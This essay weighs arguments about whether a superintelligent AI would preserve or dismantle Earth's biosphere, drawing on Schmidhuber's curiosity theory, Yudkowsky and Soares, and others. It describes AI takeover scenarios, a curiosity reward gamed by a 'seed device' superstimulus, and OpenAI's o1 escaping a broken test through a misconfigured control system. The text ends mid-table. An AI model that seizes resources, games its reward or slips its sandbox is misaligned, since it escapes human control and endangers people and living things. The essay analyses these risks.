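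One LessWrong author argues at length that an AI that spares its creators would show aliens that it is restrained enough to trust. This separate argument concerns the AI's reputation rather than what Earth can teach. It protects living people more than the information argument does, since records of dead people would be poor evidence of restraint, but it only works if distant observers can check that the people are alive and well. The author admits that faking the evidence might take fewer resources. The argument also protects forests only to the extent that people need them or aliens care about them.

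### How rare archaeology has been

There are good grounds to doubt that intelligence alone, without a practical reason, would lead a superintelligence to study its past. Landau-Taylor (2025) points out in *Will Future Civilizations Bother to Excavate Our Remains?* that all civilizations study the texts their ancestors handed down, but systematic study of ancient sites and objects is almost unique to the modern West and the societies that learned it from there. When Western archaeologists first surveyed ruins around the world, they often found that local people vaguely knew about the ruins but had never seriously investigated them.

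Landau-Taylor knows of only two earlier traditions that came close to modern archaeology. In the sixth century BC, the Neo-Babylonians dug up temples that had been in ruins for more than a thousand years, to rebuild them exactly. About 1,500 years later, scholars in Song dynasty China collected and catalogued ancient bronze vessels, and the court used their work to revive old rituals. Both traditions had narrow religious aims and died out. He thinks wealth explains little of why such traditions were rare, since any king who could mobilize scholars and labourers could have afforded to dig. In his view, modern archaeology persists because people want to understand humanity's place in the universe, and he expects later civilizations with other ideals to drop it.

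This is decent evidence that intelligence and wealth don't automatically produce an interest in the physical remains of the past. But it comes from human societies, which share most of their psychology, so a superintelligence could be far more or far less interested than any of them. A tradition of scholarship can also be lost when its teachers die, as seems to have happened in Babylonia after the Persian conquest, whereas an AI could store its methods.

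The comparison with archaeology doesn't apply to the argument about aliens. Landau-Taylor says practices that bring large, immediate material advantages, such as industrial mass production, tend to survive from one civilization to the next. He thinks archaeology brings almost none, because modern technology is far ahead of anything in a ruin. An AI that expected to meet rivals in space would study Earth for a material advantage, though perhaps one far in the future.

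His distinction between texts and ruins may be the most useful part of the analogy. A superintelligence could be as interested in its past as most civilizations have been, and satisfy that interest entirely by reading the genomes and human writings it already has on file. People who ignored a buried temple usually left it in the ground, but an AI that ignored the biosphere might still destroy it to use its carbon.

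## The argument that an AI that wants to learn would protect what it can study

In the arguments so far, the AI wants information about nature for some further purpose, such as building better molecules or predicting aliens. Another argument is about an AI that simply wants to learn, either because its designers gave it a strong drive to learn or because it can't become smarter without studying something complicated. Such an AI might protect living things because there is so much to learn about them.

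Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI, has made a version of this argument for years. In *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), an interview with The Hindu, he predicted that AIs would be "super interested in us and their origins" as long as they did not understand life and civilization. He was more guarded in *Falling Walls* (2017), an essay for a Scientific American blog, where he wrote that some AIs would stay fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", but most would care more about what robots and software could do in space.

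Schmidhuber expects AIs' fascination with life to end. "Once they understand it, they lose interest," he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*. Other AIs would then be their most interesting source of information. He thought "lack of interest" would still protect life to some extent in the long run, because almost all matter and energy lie outside the biosphere. The description of a later podcast episode, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), presents a stronger version of his view, in which AI scientists are motivated to protect life rather than harm it.

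An AI's lack of interest in destroying the biosphere would be weak protection, and it would be unrelated to what the AI could learn there. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that people are much smarter than frogs but have no desire to exterminate them, though he conceded in the same answer that people have wiped out many species by accident. He also expects trillions of different kinds of AI, and a single one with a use for Earth's carbon might be enough to end the biosphere. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that people will give AIs many conflicting goals, and that competition for physical resources will decide which of those goals spread. The goal of studying forests would have to survive that competition too.

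It also isn't clear how much of nature the early fascination would cover. In a 2024 talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber said that AI scientists would be very interested in how they emerged from civilization, which he dates back about 13,000 years. Beetles may not be part of that history, but his theory of curiosity applies to anything an AI can observe.

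### Curiosity as saved bits

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, sets out a theory that he had been developing since 1990. A learner stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter descriptions from which it could rebuild the record exactly. Any regularity in the record makes a shorter description possible. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes a few symbols to write down and saves a great many bits in describing falling apples. Whenever the learner finds a shorter description, it receives a reward:

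curiosity reward = bits needed before the discovery − bits needed after it

Both numbers refer to the same stored observations, so the reward measures what the learner has worked out and not how much new data has come in.

Suppose an AI watches a flower for 1,000 days and notes every hour whether it is open or shut. That takes 24,000 bits. The AI then notices that the flower opens at six in the morning and closes at six in the evening, except on 50 days when it stays shut. A short program for the daily rhythm might take 200 bits, and listing the exceptions takes another 500, at 10 bits for each date. Later the AI finds that the flower stays shut whenever the dawn is colder than 10°C. It already has the temperature records, so a 100-bit rule can replace the list.

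| What the AI knows | Bits needed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 24,000 | none |
| The daily rhythm and a list of exceptions | 700 | 23,300 |
| The daily rhythm and the temperature rule | 300 | 400 |
| The same, after 1,000 more days of the same behaviour | 300 | 0 |

The AI earns each reward once. Over the whole study it earns 23,700, the length of the first description minus the length of the last. Watching the flower longer adds nothing unless it does something the rules don't predict. This is why Schmidhuber expects AIs to lose interest in things they understand.

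The AI also gets no reward for complexity alone. If it had recorded 24,000 coin tosses, it would have found no shorter description of them and received no reward. Schmidhuber gives the examples of an agent that sits in the dark and one that stares at white noise on a screen. Both should get bored, because the first can already predict what it will see and the second can never learn to.

An unstudied forest lies between these extremes. It presumably contains many regularities that nobody has found. In Schmidhuber's framework, the AI tries to maximize the total curiosity reward it expects, and burning the forest would reduce that total. This seems to be the best theoretical support for his prediction, and it doesn't require the AI to find forests beautiful or useful.

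But in this framework, things to study can also compete for the agent's attention. Schmidhuber says that the agent will get bored with something if making it compressible takes more effort than making other things compressible. A forest therefore has to offer more discoveries for the effort than anything else the AI could look at or build. His instruction to store everything does little to protect the forest, because it applies to the agent's observations. He calls that data "holy" but says nothing comparable about the things it describes.

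### The seed device

In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI could earn this kind of reward much more efficiently than by studying living things. It could build a huge number of devices that each produce complicated output from a short starting number, called a "seed", and then reveal the seed. Each time, output that had looked like noise would suddenly have a short description. They think this could satisfy the AI thousands or millions of times more per second than keeping people around. According to a note on the page, Yudkowsky put this to Schmidhuber during the Q&A after his talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. The page doesn't include a reply.

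The counterexample can work even though the AI built the devices itself, because a device could still contain information the AI doesn't have. Suppose a device turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits that look random. If the AI chose the seed, it could predict every bit, and the reward would be zero. But a separate machine could draw the seed from physical noise, such as radioactive decay, and hide it until the end. The AI would then have to store all million bits, since trying every possible seed would take about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> attempts. Once the machine revealed the seed, the AI could store those 128 bits instead, because it already had the device's program. That would save 999,872 bits, over forty times as much as the flower did.

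The AI would have learned almost nothing, only a random number that helps it predict nothing else. Schmidhuber describes curiosity as a search for regularities the learner does not yet know, and someone who built the device knows exactly what kind of regularity to expect. But his formula measures saved bits, and the AI does save them. So the counterexample works against the formula as written, even if it is a weak objection to the ordinary idea of curiosity.

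Changing the formula to count running time as well would do little to exclude the devices. Schmidhuber's paper includes such a version, in which halving a program's running time is worth one bit. Even if running the generator took a thousand times as long as printing the stored output, the penalty would be only about ten bits out of a million.

Two of his earlier designs look more promising. One from 1991 based the reward on lasting changes to the learner's predictor, so noise earned little because it barely changed the predictor. A revealed seed would probably earn little for the same reason, since it doesn't help with the next device. In a design from 1997, two programs proposed experiments and bet against each other on the results. If one kept winning by hiding seeds, the other would presumably learn to refuse those bets, and the winnings would stop. The pair could never have increased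 their total in any case, because one program's gain was the other's loss.

Patching one loophole would probably not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. They object more broadly that Schmidhuber noticed a way for the AI to get some of what it wanted and did not ask how it could get the most. They compare this with an old hope in biology that predators might evolve to restrain themselves for the good of their group. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. Some beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals that preferred larvae, but none evolved to eat less.

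The beetles show that a selection process can meet its stated target in a way nobody hoped for. They are weaker evidence about an AI whose goals come from messy training, because it may not have one simple target. Schmidhuber's paper usually treats curiosity as an extra reward that helps an agent learn when other rewards are rare. An AI built this way would have less reason to fill the solar system with seed devices, but whether it kept the forests would depend heavily on its other goals.

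### Novelty that a computer can't supply

The LessWrong post *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* has an answer to the seed device, although it doesn't mention it. Its argument is meant to cover an AI with any goal, so it doesn't rely on anyone building in curiosity. The post describes learning as a way of compressing the world. Better compression gives an AI more accurate beliefs, which help it reach its goals. Almost any AI will therefore want to become more intelligent, which requires encountering complicated things it hasn't yet compressed.

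The post then distinguishes simulated complexity from complexity in the physical world. It calls a simulation "sterile" because the AI already has the pattern that generates it and can only discover the consequences of what it knows. The post argues that real complexity is scarce, since stars and gas planets have little of it, and that life on Earth together with human civilization is the largest known source. An AI that destroyed this source would be destroying its own training data. The post is mainly about saving humanity, which it compares to the silver mine of Potosí. The comparison is a poor fit for an argument about preservation, because people usually empty a mine.

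This reasoning works for seed devices, since an AI that wants knowledge in order to achieve something else gains nothing from a random number, however many bits it saves. But the claim that simulations are sterile goes too far. A program that knows the rules of a game could in principle work out perfect play from them, but it can still learn a lot by playing. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that an IBM network learned backgammon in the 1990s by playing against itself. Bennett's almanac is another example, since all of its value lies in calculation already done.

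A simulation can't reveal a fact about the outside world that nobody put into it. If an unknown fungus makes a molecule with a surprising effect, the AI will not find that out from self-play. It might predict the molecule's effect from physics, but not the existence of the fungus, which depends on how life happened to evolve.

At least three other sources of novelty don't have the seed device's problem. The first is mathematics, which an AI could do for a very long time without any forest. Schmidhuber counts pure mathematicians among the people driven by compression progress, and a new theorem, unlike a revealed seed, may help to prove many others. An AI could also run physical experiments on new materials or chemical mixtures, whose results would come from the outside world just as much as a beetle's behaviour does. And if Schmidhuber is right that there will be trillions of kinds of AI,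 they could study one another, which he expects them to prefer.

A reader of the complexity post raised a similar objection. The reader asked how likely it is that a happy and mostly undisturbed human society is the best way to arrange molecules so that they keep producing surprises, and suggested that engineered organisms or a carefully designed chaotic mechanism might do better. The author replied that interfering with real complexity contaminates the data, much as training a language model on other models' output does, and that people care more about the patterns of nature than about those of computer games.

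The reply gives an AI a reason not to meddle with a forest it is studying. It doesn't show that the forest is better to study than a new chaotic mechanism somewhere else, and the AI could leave the forest alone only if it didn't need the space. As for the claim that people prefer nature to computer games, many seem to prefer the games, and human taste is a poor guide to an AI's.

The post offers some evidence that advanced societies come to value complexity: the strength of the environmental movement, the protection of Nicobar islanders from outside contact, and the sterilization of Mars probes so that they don't carry life from Earth. These are real efforts at restraint, but they come from one species, and the same societies have driven many other species extinct. The post calls the argument speculative and suggests checking whether AI models show any preference for complexity, which would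 be better evidence than human habits.

The argument also assumes that the AI still has a use for more intelligence. An AI does need something complicated to learn from, but not necessarily everything complicated that exists. The post responds with the example of a paperclip-making AI that may one day meet a rival, and so wants every pattern that might conceivably help it. This resembles the argument about preparing for aliens and has the same weakness. A small chance that some pattern in a rainforest would help is a reason to keep the rainforest only if that chance is worth more to the AI than the resources it would give up by keeping it.

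### Musk's maximally curious AI

Elon Musk applied a similar idea when he launched xAI in 2023, proposing to make its AI "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, quotes Musk's argument that an AI that tried to understand the universe would be good for humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". Musk added that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars.

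Musk preferred this to programming an AI with morality because somebody would have to choose whose morality to use. He also worried that training an AI to have good values might make it easy for the AI to flip to the opposite ones.

The comparison with Mars arguably fits the biosphere better than it fits people. Earth is harder to explain than Mars in large part because it is covered in living things, as it already was a million years before the first city. If Musk is right about what a curious AI would find interesting, such an AI should want to preserve other species as well as humans.

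Alexander liked the spirit of the plan but thought it wouldn't work, and would be bad if it did. He doubted that anyone could reliably give an AI the intended kind of curiosity. Trainers can reward behaviour that looks curious, such as exploring the jungle or sending probes to distant moons, but several different goals might produce that behaviour. An AI that had learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system might eventually prefer the solar system to be empty, because then it would have nothing left to be wrong about.

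This example describes an AI that wants the world to be simple, whereas Schmidhuber's learner wants to find simplicity it had not noticed, and would be bored by an empty solar system. Alexander also suggested that an AI might replace people with random noise because noise is more complex, but Schmidhuber had ruled that out years before. However, Alexander guessed that most formal definitions of curiosity have some "superstimulus", which people would find very dull but which scores extremely well. The seed device is a superstimulus for the saved-bits formula.

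By 2025 there was some practical evidence about how hard it is to instil such a trait. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Musk complained that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", and he came to think that the underlying model was the problem and that xAI should train new versions on cleaner data. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would make an AI care about truth. The incident supports Alexander's point about training, but it provides very little evidence about whether a genuinely curious superintelligence would preserve the biosphere.

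Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. Neither are forests if the AI values all truths equally, since it could produce truths by doing arithmetic instead of studying trees. If it prefers deep or surprising truths, forests are more likely to survive, but their fate then depends on exactly what the AI counts as deep or surprising.

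*maximal curiousity is not useful*, another critique of Musk's plan, points out that truth can be valued for its usefulness or for its own sake. A child who loves dinosaurs wants to know about them whether or not the knowledge is useful. Musk's plan needs an AI with an interest more like the child's, which is in dinosaurs rather than truth in general. An AI that was attached to living things in that way might protect them, but Musk would have to give it that attachment deliberately. He would then still face the problem of choosing its values, which he had hoped to avoid.

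### What happens to the things a curious AI studies

Alexander's shortest objection is that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as flourishing, or make half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might keep people in tanks and experiment on them. Even if it began by making people happy, it would eventually learn all it could from that and try something else, as researchers have done with colonies of contented rats.

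Fruit flies are a less discouraging example for the survival of the biosphere. Studying a species can keep it going even when individuals suffer, as happens with fruit flies, because laboratories keep breeding more of them. But laboratories do this for only a few species that are convenient to study, and those species don't make up a biosphere.

Schmidhuber's theory also implies that a curious AI would intervene in what it studies, because his learner chooses the actions that it expects to lead to the fastest progress. A mature forest changes slowly, so an AI might learn more from it in a year by removing the predators or flooding half of it than by watching. Human researchers similarly found out what CRISPR does by altering bacteria.

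The complexity post predicts the opposite, that a superintelligence would watch silently so as not to spoil its data. Observation and experiment answer different questions. To learn how an ecosystem behaves when left alone, the AI has to leave one alone, but to learn what a predator does for the ecosystem, it may have to remove the predator. An AI that ran many such experiments would still want some untouched land for comparison. It would protect that land only while the experiments ran, and the area might be quite small.

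The AI might instead study life in computer simulations. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals because they were inconvenient, and run simulations, most of them crude. He thinks it would then lose interest even in those and take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator. He is partly joking about the accelerator, but it illustrates the problem fairly. Particle physics is also a way to understand the universe, and an AI that wanted only to understand as much as possible could decide that it would learn more from the accelerator than from the planet.

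## The argument that a superintelligence would replace the biosphere

Scott Alexander's imagined AI takes the Earth apart because it has found a use for the planet that it prefers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect almost any superintelligence to do much the same unless it specifically cares about living things. They write mainly about human survival, but most of their reasoning also applies to forests and microbes.

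Soares thinks an AI could destroy life on Earth without wishing to harm it. Matter and energy help with nearly any large goal, and living things take up some of both. An AI that is indifferent to living things would therefore gain something, however small, by using a forest. It would lose nothing when the forest died, so it would need a reason to spare it.

The usual objection is that space contains far more matter and energy than the biosphere does. Soares answers that the AI can use both, as long as it gets more out of a forest than it uses to harvest it. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, makes the same point using the example of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with a fortune of about $170 billion. Arnault could give a stranger $77 without noticing, but he would do so only if he wanted to.

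Another reason Soares expects an AI to kill people is that they might build a rival AI, but this doesn't apply to forests or microbes.

One argument against the replacement view doesn't apply to forests. A critic points out that powerful groups often avoid weaker ones instead of destroying them, because desperate opponents retaliate and make the fight harder. On this account, greater ability makes it easier to avoid people as well as to destroy them, so we can't assume that a more capable AI would be more destructive. But a rainforest doesn't retaliate, and avoiding it means giving up the resources it occupies, which may become more valuable to the AI as its technology improves.

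### Losing nature by accident

An AI could wipe out most of the biosphere without wanting any of the atoms in it. People have wiped out many rainforest species they never thought about.

Waste heat is one way a superintelligence could destroy the biosphere. Nearly all the energy that a factory or data centre uses ends up as heat. Humanity now uses roughly 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so the heat from human industry barely warms the planet as a whole. But if an AI powered its factories with nuclear fusion, started from humanity's current energy use and doubled it every year, its waste heat would within 13 years equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

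The planet would then have to radiate twice as much heat. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the planet's absolute temperature would have to rise by about 19%. From today's average of 15°C, the surface would warm to nearly 70°C, and the extra water vapour in the air would trap more heat and warm it further. Forests would die long before that, though *Thermus aquaticus*, the hot-spring bacterium that supplied the enzyme for PCR, grows best at around 70°C and might do well for a short time.

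This calculation assumes that the AI keeps its factories on Earth. If it moved them into space, their waste heat would no longer be a problem, but they might block Earth's sunlight. Soares expects an AI with large goals to enclose the Sun in a Dyson swarm, a mass of collectors that captures most of its light, or to take the Sun apart. He says the biosphere would freeze in either case.

If a swarm of solar collectors surrounded the Sun, the Earth might not freeze. The collectors would have to give off the energy they used, mostly as infrared. If they orbited closer to the Sun than the Earth does and radiated evenly in all directions, about as much energy would reach the Earth as before. But plants can't use that infrared for photosynthesis, so they would die even though the planet stayed warm. This is why Yudkowsky describes sparing the Earth as leaving a hole in the swarm for ordinary sunlight.

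Some life would survive such an accident for a while. Certain microbes deep in the Earth's crust live on chemical energy from rocks and need neither sunlight nor oxygen. They would be safe from a swarm but not from an AI that mined the whole planet.

An AI that had no use for the biosphere's atoms could still destroy the biosphere through the side effects of its industry. To prevent this, the AI would have to plan its industry around the biosphere, which it would do only if it placed some value on preserving it.

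### Why being useful may not be enough

A biosphere full of useful information does have some value, even to an AI with no affection for it. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that some value isn't enough. A capable AI would compare the biosphere with the best thing it could make from the same matter and energy. It would keep the biosphere only if

value of the biosphere as it is > value of the best replacement − cost of making the replacement

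The right-hand side is the opportunity cost of keeping nature, which is the value the AI would get from the best alternative use of those resources.

Some people hope that trade would protect the weaker party. They cite Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky accepts the law and gives an example with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

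| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is better at both jobs and still saves an hour by trading. But the law of comparative advantage assumes that Sylvania continues to exist. If the hours measured the use of a field instead of labour, and Freedonia's methods worked just as well on Sylvania's field, Freedonia would gain 50 hours of use by seizing it. That is enough to make about 57 more hot dogs with buns, while trade saves Freedonia only one hour. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than their land.

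The biosphere is in Sylvania's position if the information it supplies has a little value, but less than the resources it occupies. The example doesn't show whether this is the case. If the information were valuable enough and the AI couldn't get it elsewhere, the same comparison would favour keeping the biosphere.

Soares uses cows to explain why usefulness protects some animals today. He thinks one big reason people don't kill all the cows is that nobody can yet rearrange a cow's atoms into something more useful. He suggests that the number of cows may collapse if companies succeed in growing meat without animals. A reader objected that people already turn cows into parts, but people also breed more cows, because a herd is still the best available way to make beef and milk.

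The same answer applies to bees, which the critic quoted above offers as a counterexample. People could exterminate bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. This is good evidence that a powerful species will look after a weaker one it needs, but it is much less informative about what would happen if somebody invented a cheaper pollinator.

People may keep a useful animal without preserving its wild form. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, died out in 1627, while its descendants spread across the world because people had bred them to be more useful. An AI might likewise keep a few organisms it had redesigned to produce useful chemicals and let their wild relatives disappear. It would then lose much of the historical information in those relatives, as well as any molecules it hadn't examined.

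The history of horses shows what can happen to animals when machines do their work better. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s. Cars, lorries and tractors took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million remained. The population has since partly recovered, to nearly seven million horses by recent industry estimates, and people keep most of them for riding, showing and racing. Soares would say that these horses exist because some people enjoy having them around, and he agrees that an AI that felt this way about people would not kill them.

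For an AI that wants molecular information, the equivalent of the car would be a laboratory or simulation that could design molecules as good as nature's with less effort. The cow example would apply until the AI had such a tool, and the horse example would apply afterwards. Soares's view here is quite close to Tim Tyler's, except that Tyler expected the first period to last long enough to matter and expected the AI to keep something afterwards.

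One difference between horses and wild nature supports Tyler's case. An unwanted horse costs money because somebody has to buy its hay, whereas a forest feeds itself, and people have left many forests standing just because they had no plans for the land. But forests need sunlight, and an AI that could use all the sunlight would have a use for the land it falls on.

### What people do with nature

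People are far more capable than other animals and still try to preserve them. Some people hope that a superintelligence would treat humanity, or the whole biosphere, the same way. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against this hope, mainly because they expect an AI to end up with strange desires of its own, which would make human habits a poor guide to what it would preserve. They also think that a humanlike urge to preserve would be bad for those being preserved, because the human urge is patchy and mixed up with everything else people care about.

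By "patchy" they mainly mean that people decide what to save according to their other values, as with the pandas and the giant earwig. Many would be glad to be rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which according to the supplement kills half a million children a year, and some already worry about the suffering of wild animals. Conservation also often loses to other aims, but they allow that this may be a result of limited technology, and that richer people with better tools could have both.

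This mixture of motives had put 18.45% of land and inland waters and 10.03% of the sea in protected and conserved areas by August 2026, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*, a database that governments and communities contribute to. In 2022 governments promised to reach 30% of each by 2030. Their current commitments would fall short, according to UA.News' *UN report*, a summary of a United Nations assessment from October 2026.

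| | Protected, August 2026 | Expected by 2030 if countries keep their commitments | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and inland waters | 18.45% | 26% | 30% |
| Sea | 10.03% | 12% | 30% |

Protected areas did not cover more than 10% of the sea until 2026, six years after the deadline governments had set. *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026), a press release from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), also reports that they cover just 1.66% of the high seas, the waters outside any country's control. The high seas make up more than 60% of the ocean's surface.

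Legal protection can also mean very little in practice. Mongabay (2026) reports that only about 3.3% of the ocean has full or high protection, which rules out fishing and other activities that might do serious damage. UA.News' *COP17 in Yerevan* puts spending on protected areas at about $24 billion a year, around 0.02% of the world's economic output, when $100–180 billion is needed. It also reports that only 14% of threatened species have adequate protection for their habitat.

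As of 3 December 2026, 28% of the species on IUCN's Red List (50,633 of 180,090) were threatened with extinction. The share is 44% for freshwater molluscs (Nitnaware, *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction*). The list covers only a small part of all species, and biologists know least about the unglamorous ones. Down To Earth's *CBD COP17* reports that the world is on course to meet only one of its 23 biodiversity targets for 2030.

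But conservation also works when people put effort into it. The number of adult sei whales has probably tripled since the mid-1970s, from around 15,000 to around 45,000, after most hunting stopped. Nitnaware, in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*, notes that the population may still be 50–70% below its 1956 level. Hunters had wiped out the wild Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, by the 1970s. Zoos and governments bred captive animals and released them, and more than 1,200 adults now live in the wild.

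Supporters of the replacement view can fairly say that humans have left most of nature unprotected, even though they evolved in it, depend on it and often say they love it. They can add that much of the unprotected part survives because people can't yet make better use of it, which is how Soares explains the cows. But they shouldn't treat this lack of protection as a forecast, because much of it comes from people who need farmland, fish or money, and a superintelligence might not face such shortages.

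Those who expect preservation can argue that a weak concern for nature has saved a lot. Spending 0.02 per cent of the world's income helps to maintain parks and reserves on nearly a fifth of the land, although that figure excludes the value of the farming and mining that people give up there. An AI with the same modest concern and far greater wealth might save much more. But this argument applies only to an AI that has the concern, and we can infer very little from human behaviour about how likely that is.

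People care about some species much more than others, which is a bigger problem for the argument from information than for the hope of saving wildlife in general. They favor large, attractive animals, but useful information can come from any species. The enzyme that made PCR practical, for example, came from a bacterium that lives in hot springs. An AI that had picked up human taste might protect whales and let microbes die out before anyone had studied their chemistry.

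### Whether the AI would want that much

The replacement argument assumes that a superintelligence can always achieve its goals a little better with more resources. An AI that wanted only a few gigawatts of power would have no reason to dim the Sun.

Yudkowsky argues that AI companies would not settle for an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that can cure cancer, and he doubts that an easygoing mind could do that. Training on harder and harder problems makes an AI more persistent.

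His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system on the computer running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

This is good evidence of persistence, but not of a desire for ever more resources. o1's task was finished once it had the text. Yudkowsky also mentions Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn, but its goal doesn't extend beyond the board. An AI could be just as relentless about curing cancer and have no use for the sunlight once it had succeeded.

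The technical answer tries to cover even an AI that is content with any good-enough outcome. Building a second AI that tries to get as much as possible may also be good enough, so the first AI's goal doesn't rule it out. Yudkowsky adds that training would probably give an AI a jumble of perhaps a hundred desires. If even one has no limit in space, time or effort, the AI can always satisfy it slightly better by using more energy.

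The second point seems stronger than the first, because a contented AI that is allowed to build a greedy one doesn't have to do so.

It is also a claim about what training tends to produce, and nobody has observed a superintelligence's desires. Yudkowsky can still argue that AIs might vary as people do. Many people stop working once they are comfortable, but a few keep going, and one insatiable AI among many might be enough to use up the sunlight. Whether the other AIs would stop it depends on what they wanted and how powerful they were.

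### A slight preference for nature

Even an AI that wants unlimited resources might spare the biosphere if it valued the biosphere slightly and had to give up very little to spare it. Suppose an AI mainly wants to calculate digits of π, but also values the existing biosphere as much as a billionth of all the digits it could ever calculate. It would leave the Earth alone if doing so reduced that total by less than a billionth.

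Owen Cotton-Barratt finds something like this plausible. He argues that many people value conservation and that it may be a fairly simple goal to point an AI towards, so some version of it could survive in an AI whose other goals had gone wrong. One planet would be a tiny part of what such an AI could expect to own.

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared would spare the Earth, and says the size of the solar system would then hardly matter, but he objects that nobody knows how to make an AI care. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as getting its goals entirely right, if the caring is to last as the AI grows more capable and reflects on its goals.

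Yudkowsky also argues that chance won't save the biosphere. If Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money before he had made three billion gifts, and there are far more possible gifts than that. But an AI trained on human writing doesn't acquire its concerns at random. Its training data contains a great deal about protecting forests and almost nothing about most of the other things the AI might care about. That makes some concern for nature much more likely than it would be by chance, though that concern could easily be distorted.

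The AI would also have to prefer this particular biosphere. An AI that liked complex living things in general might get more of what it liked by replacing existing ecosystems with ones it designed. Soares similarly argues that an AI that enjoyed people's company might enjoy puppets made from their atoms even more. An AI that had inherited only the human fondness for pandas could satisfy it by keeping pandas on a few mountainsides of bamboo, and use the rest of the planet for something else.

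## Recording the biosphere and then dismantling it

An AI that wants both nature's information and its matter may be able to get both by recording the biosphere in enough detail to answer its later questions, then building something else out of the original. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, kills humanity with engineered diseases, and has robots scan the victims' brains to keep copies "for future study or revival". An AI could similarly scan a forest, preferably before cutting it down.

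This is the strongest reply to the arguments for conservation because it accepts nearly everything in them. Tyler may be right that organisms hold useful results and evidence about aliens, and Schmidhuber may be right that a curious AI would find them fascinating. But those arguments are all about what the AI can learn. Once it has a copy, its remaining reason to keep the original is

reason to keep the original = value of what the original can teach − value of what the record can teach

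If the record is perfect, dismantling the biosphere loses no information, however valuable that information is. The reply works even if nobody could reproduce evolution's results from scratch, since copying a genome doesn't require knowing how to design one. It fails only if the AI values living things for their own sake.

So a great deal depends on how good the record could be.

### How large the record would be

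DNA has four letters, so each letter takes two bits to store. According to Blaxter, Lewin and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth BioGenome Project Phase II*, biologists broadly agree that Earth has at least ten million species of eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. These include all animals, plants and fungi and many single-celled creatures. If the average genome is a billion letters long, one genome for each species comes to

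10,000,000 species × 1,000,000,000 letters × 2 bits = 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits, or 2.5 petabytes

About a hundred large hard drives would hold that. The assumed average genome length is roughly right, because Blaxter and colleagues expect their next 150,000 genomes to contain more than 200 trillion letters, or about 1.3 billion each. Bacteria and similar microbes have far smaller genomes, averaging about 3.2 million letters, so even a billion kinds of them would add only 0.8 petabytes.

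*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts all the DNA on Earth at 5.3 × 10<sup>37</sup> letters, give or take about two thirds. That is about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> times as much as one genome per species, which would take up 2.5 petabytes. Any one of the leading supercomputers of the time could store those 2.5 petabytes, but storing all the DNA would take about 10<sup>21</sup> such machines.

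Nearly all of the difference comes from repetition. Landenmark and colleagues multiplied the number of cells by the size of the genome, so a single oak counts once for every cell in it, although almost all of those cells carry the same DNA. They counted every copy deliberately because, they argue, even clones interact with their surroundings separately, and a species dies out if its population falls too low. They compare the DNA of a truly redundant organism to a backup. Their method makes sense for studying how the biosphere sustains itself, but an AI that wants only the information in the DNA needs just one copy and a list of the differences.

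That list would be fairly short too. Suppose the AI samples a thousand individuals of each species, and each differs from the reference genome at one letter in a thousand, roughly as two people do. Four bytes are enough to record the position and letter of each difference, so each individual takes four megabytes and the whole list takes 40 petabytes. But finding the ten billion specimens, many of them rare or too small to see, would be much harder than storing the results.

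### What one genome per species leaves out

The 2.5-petabyte record lacks at least six things, including variation between individuals. A more detailed scan could capture part of each, but some of what can be learned from organisms appears only while they are alive and reacting to something.

| Missing from the record | What a detailed scan could capture | What appears only while life goes on |
|---|---|---|
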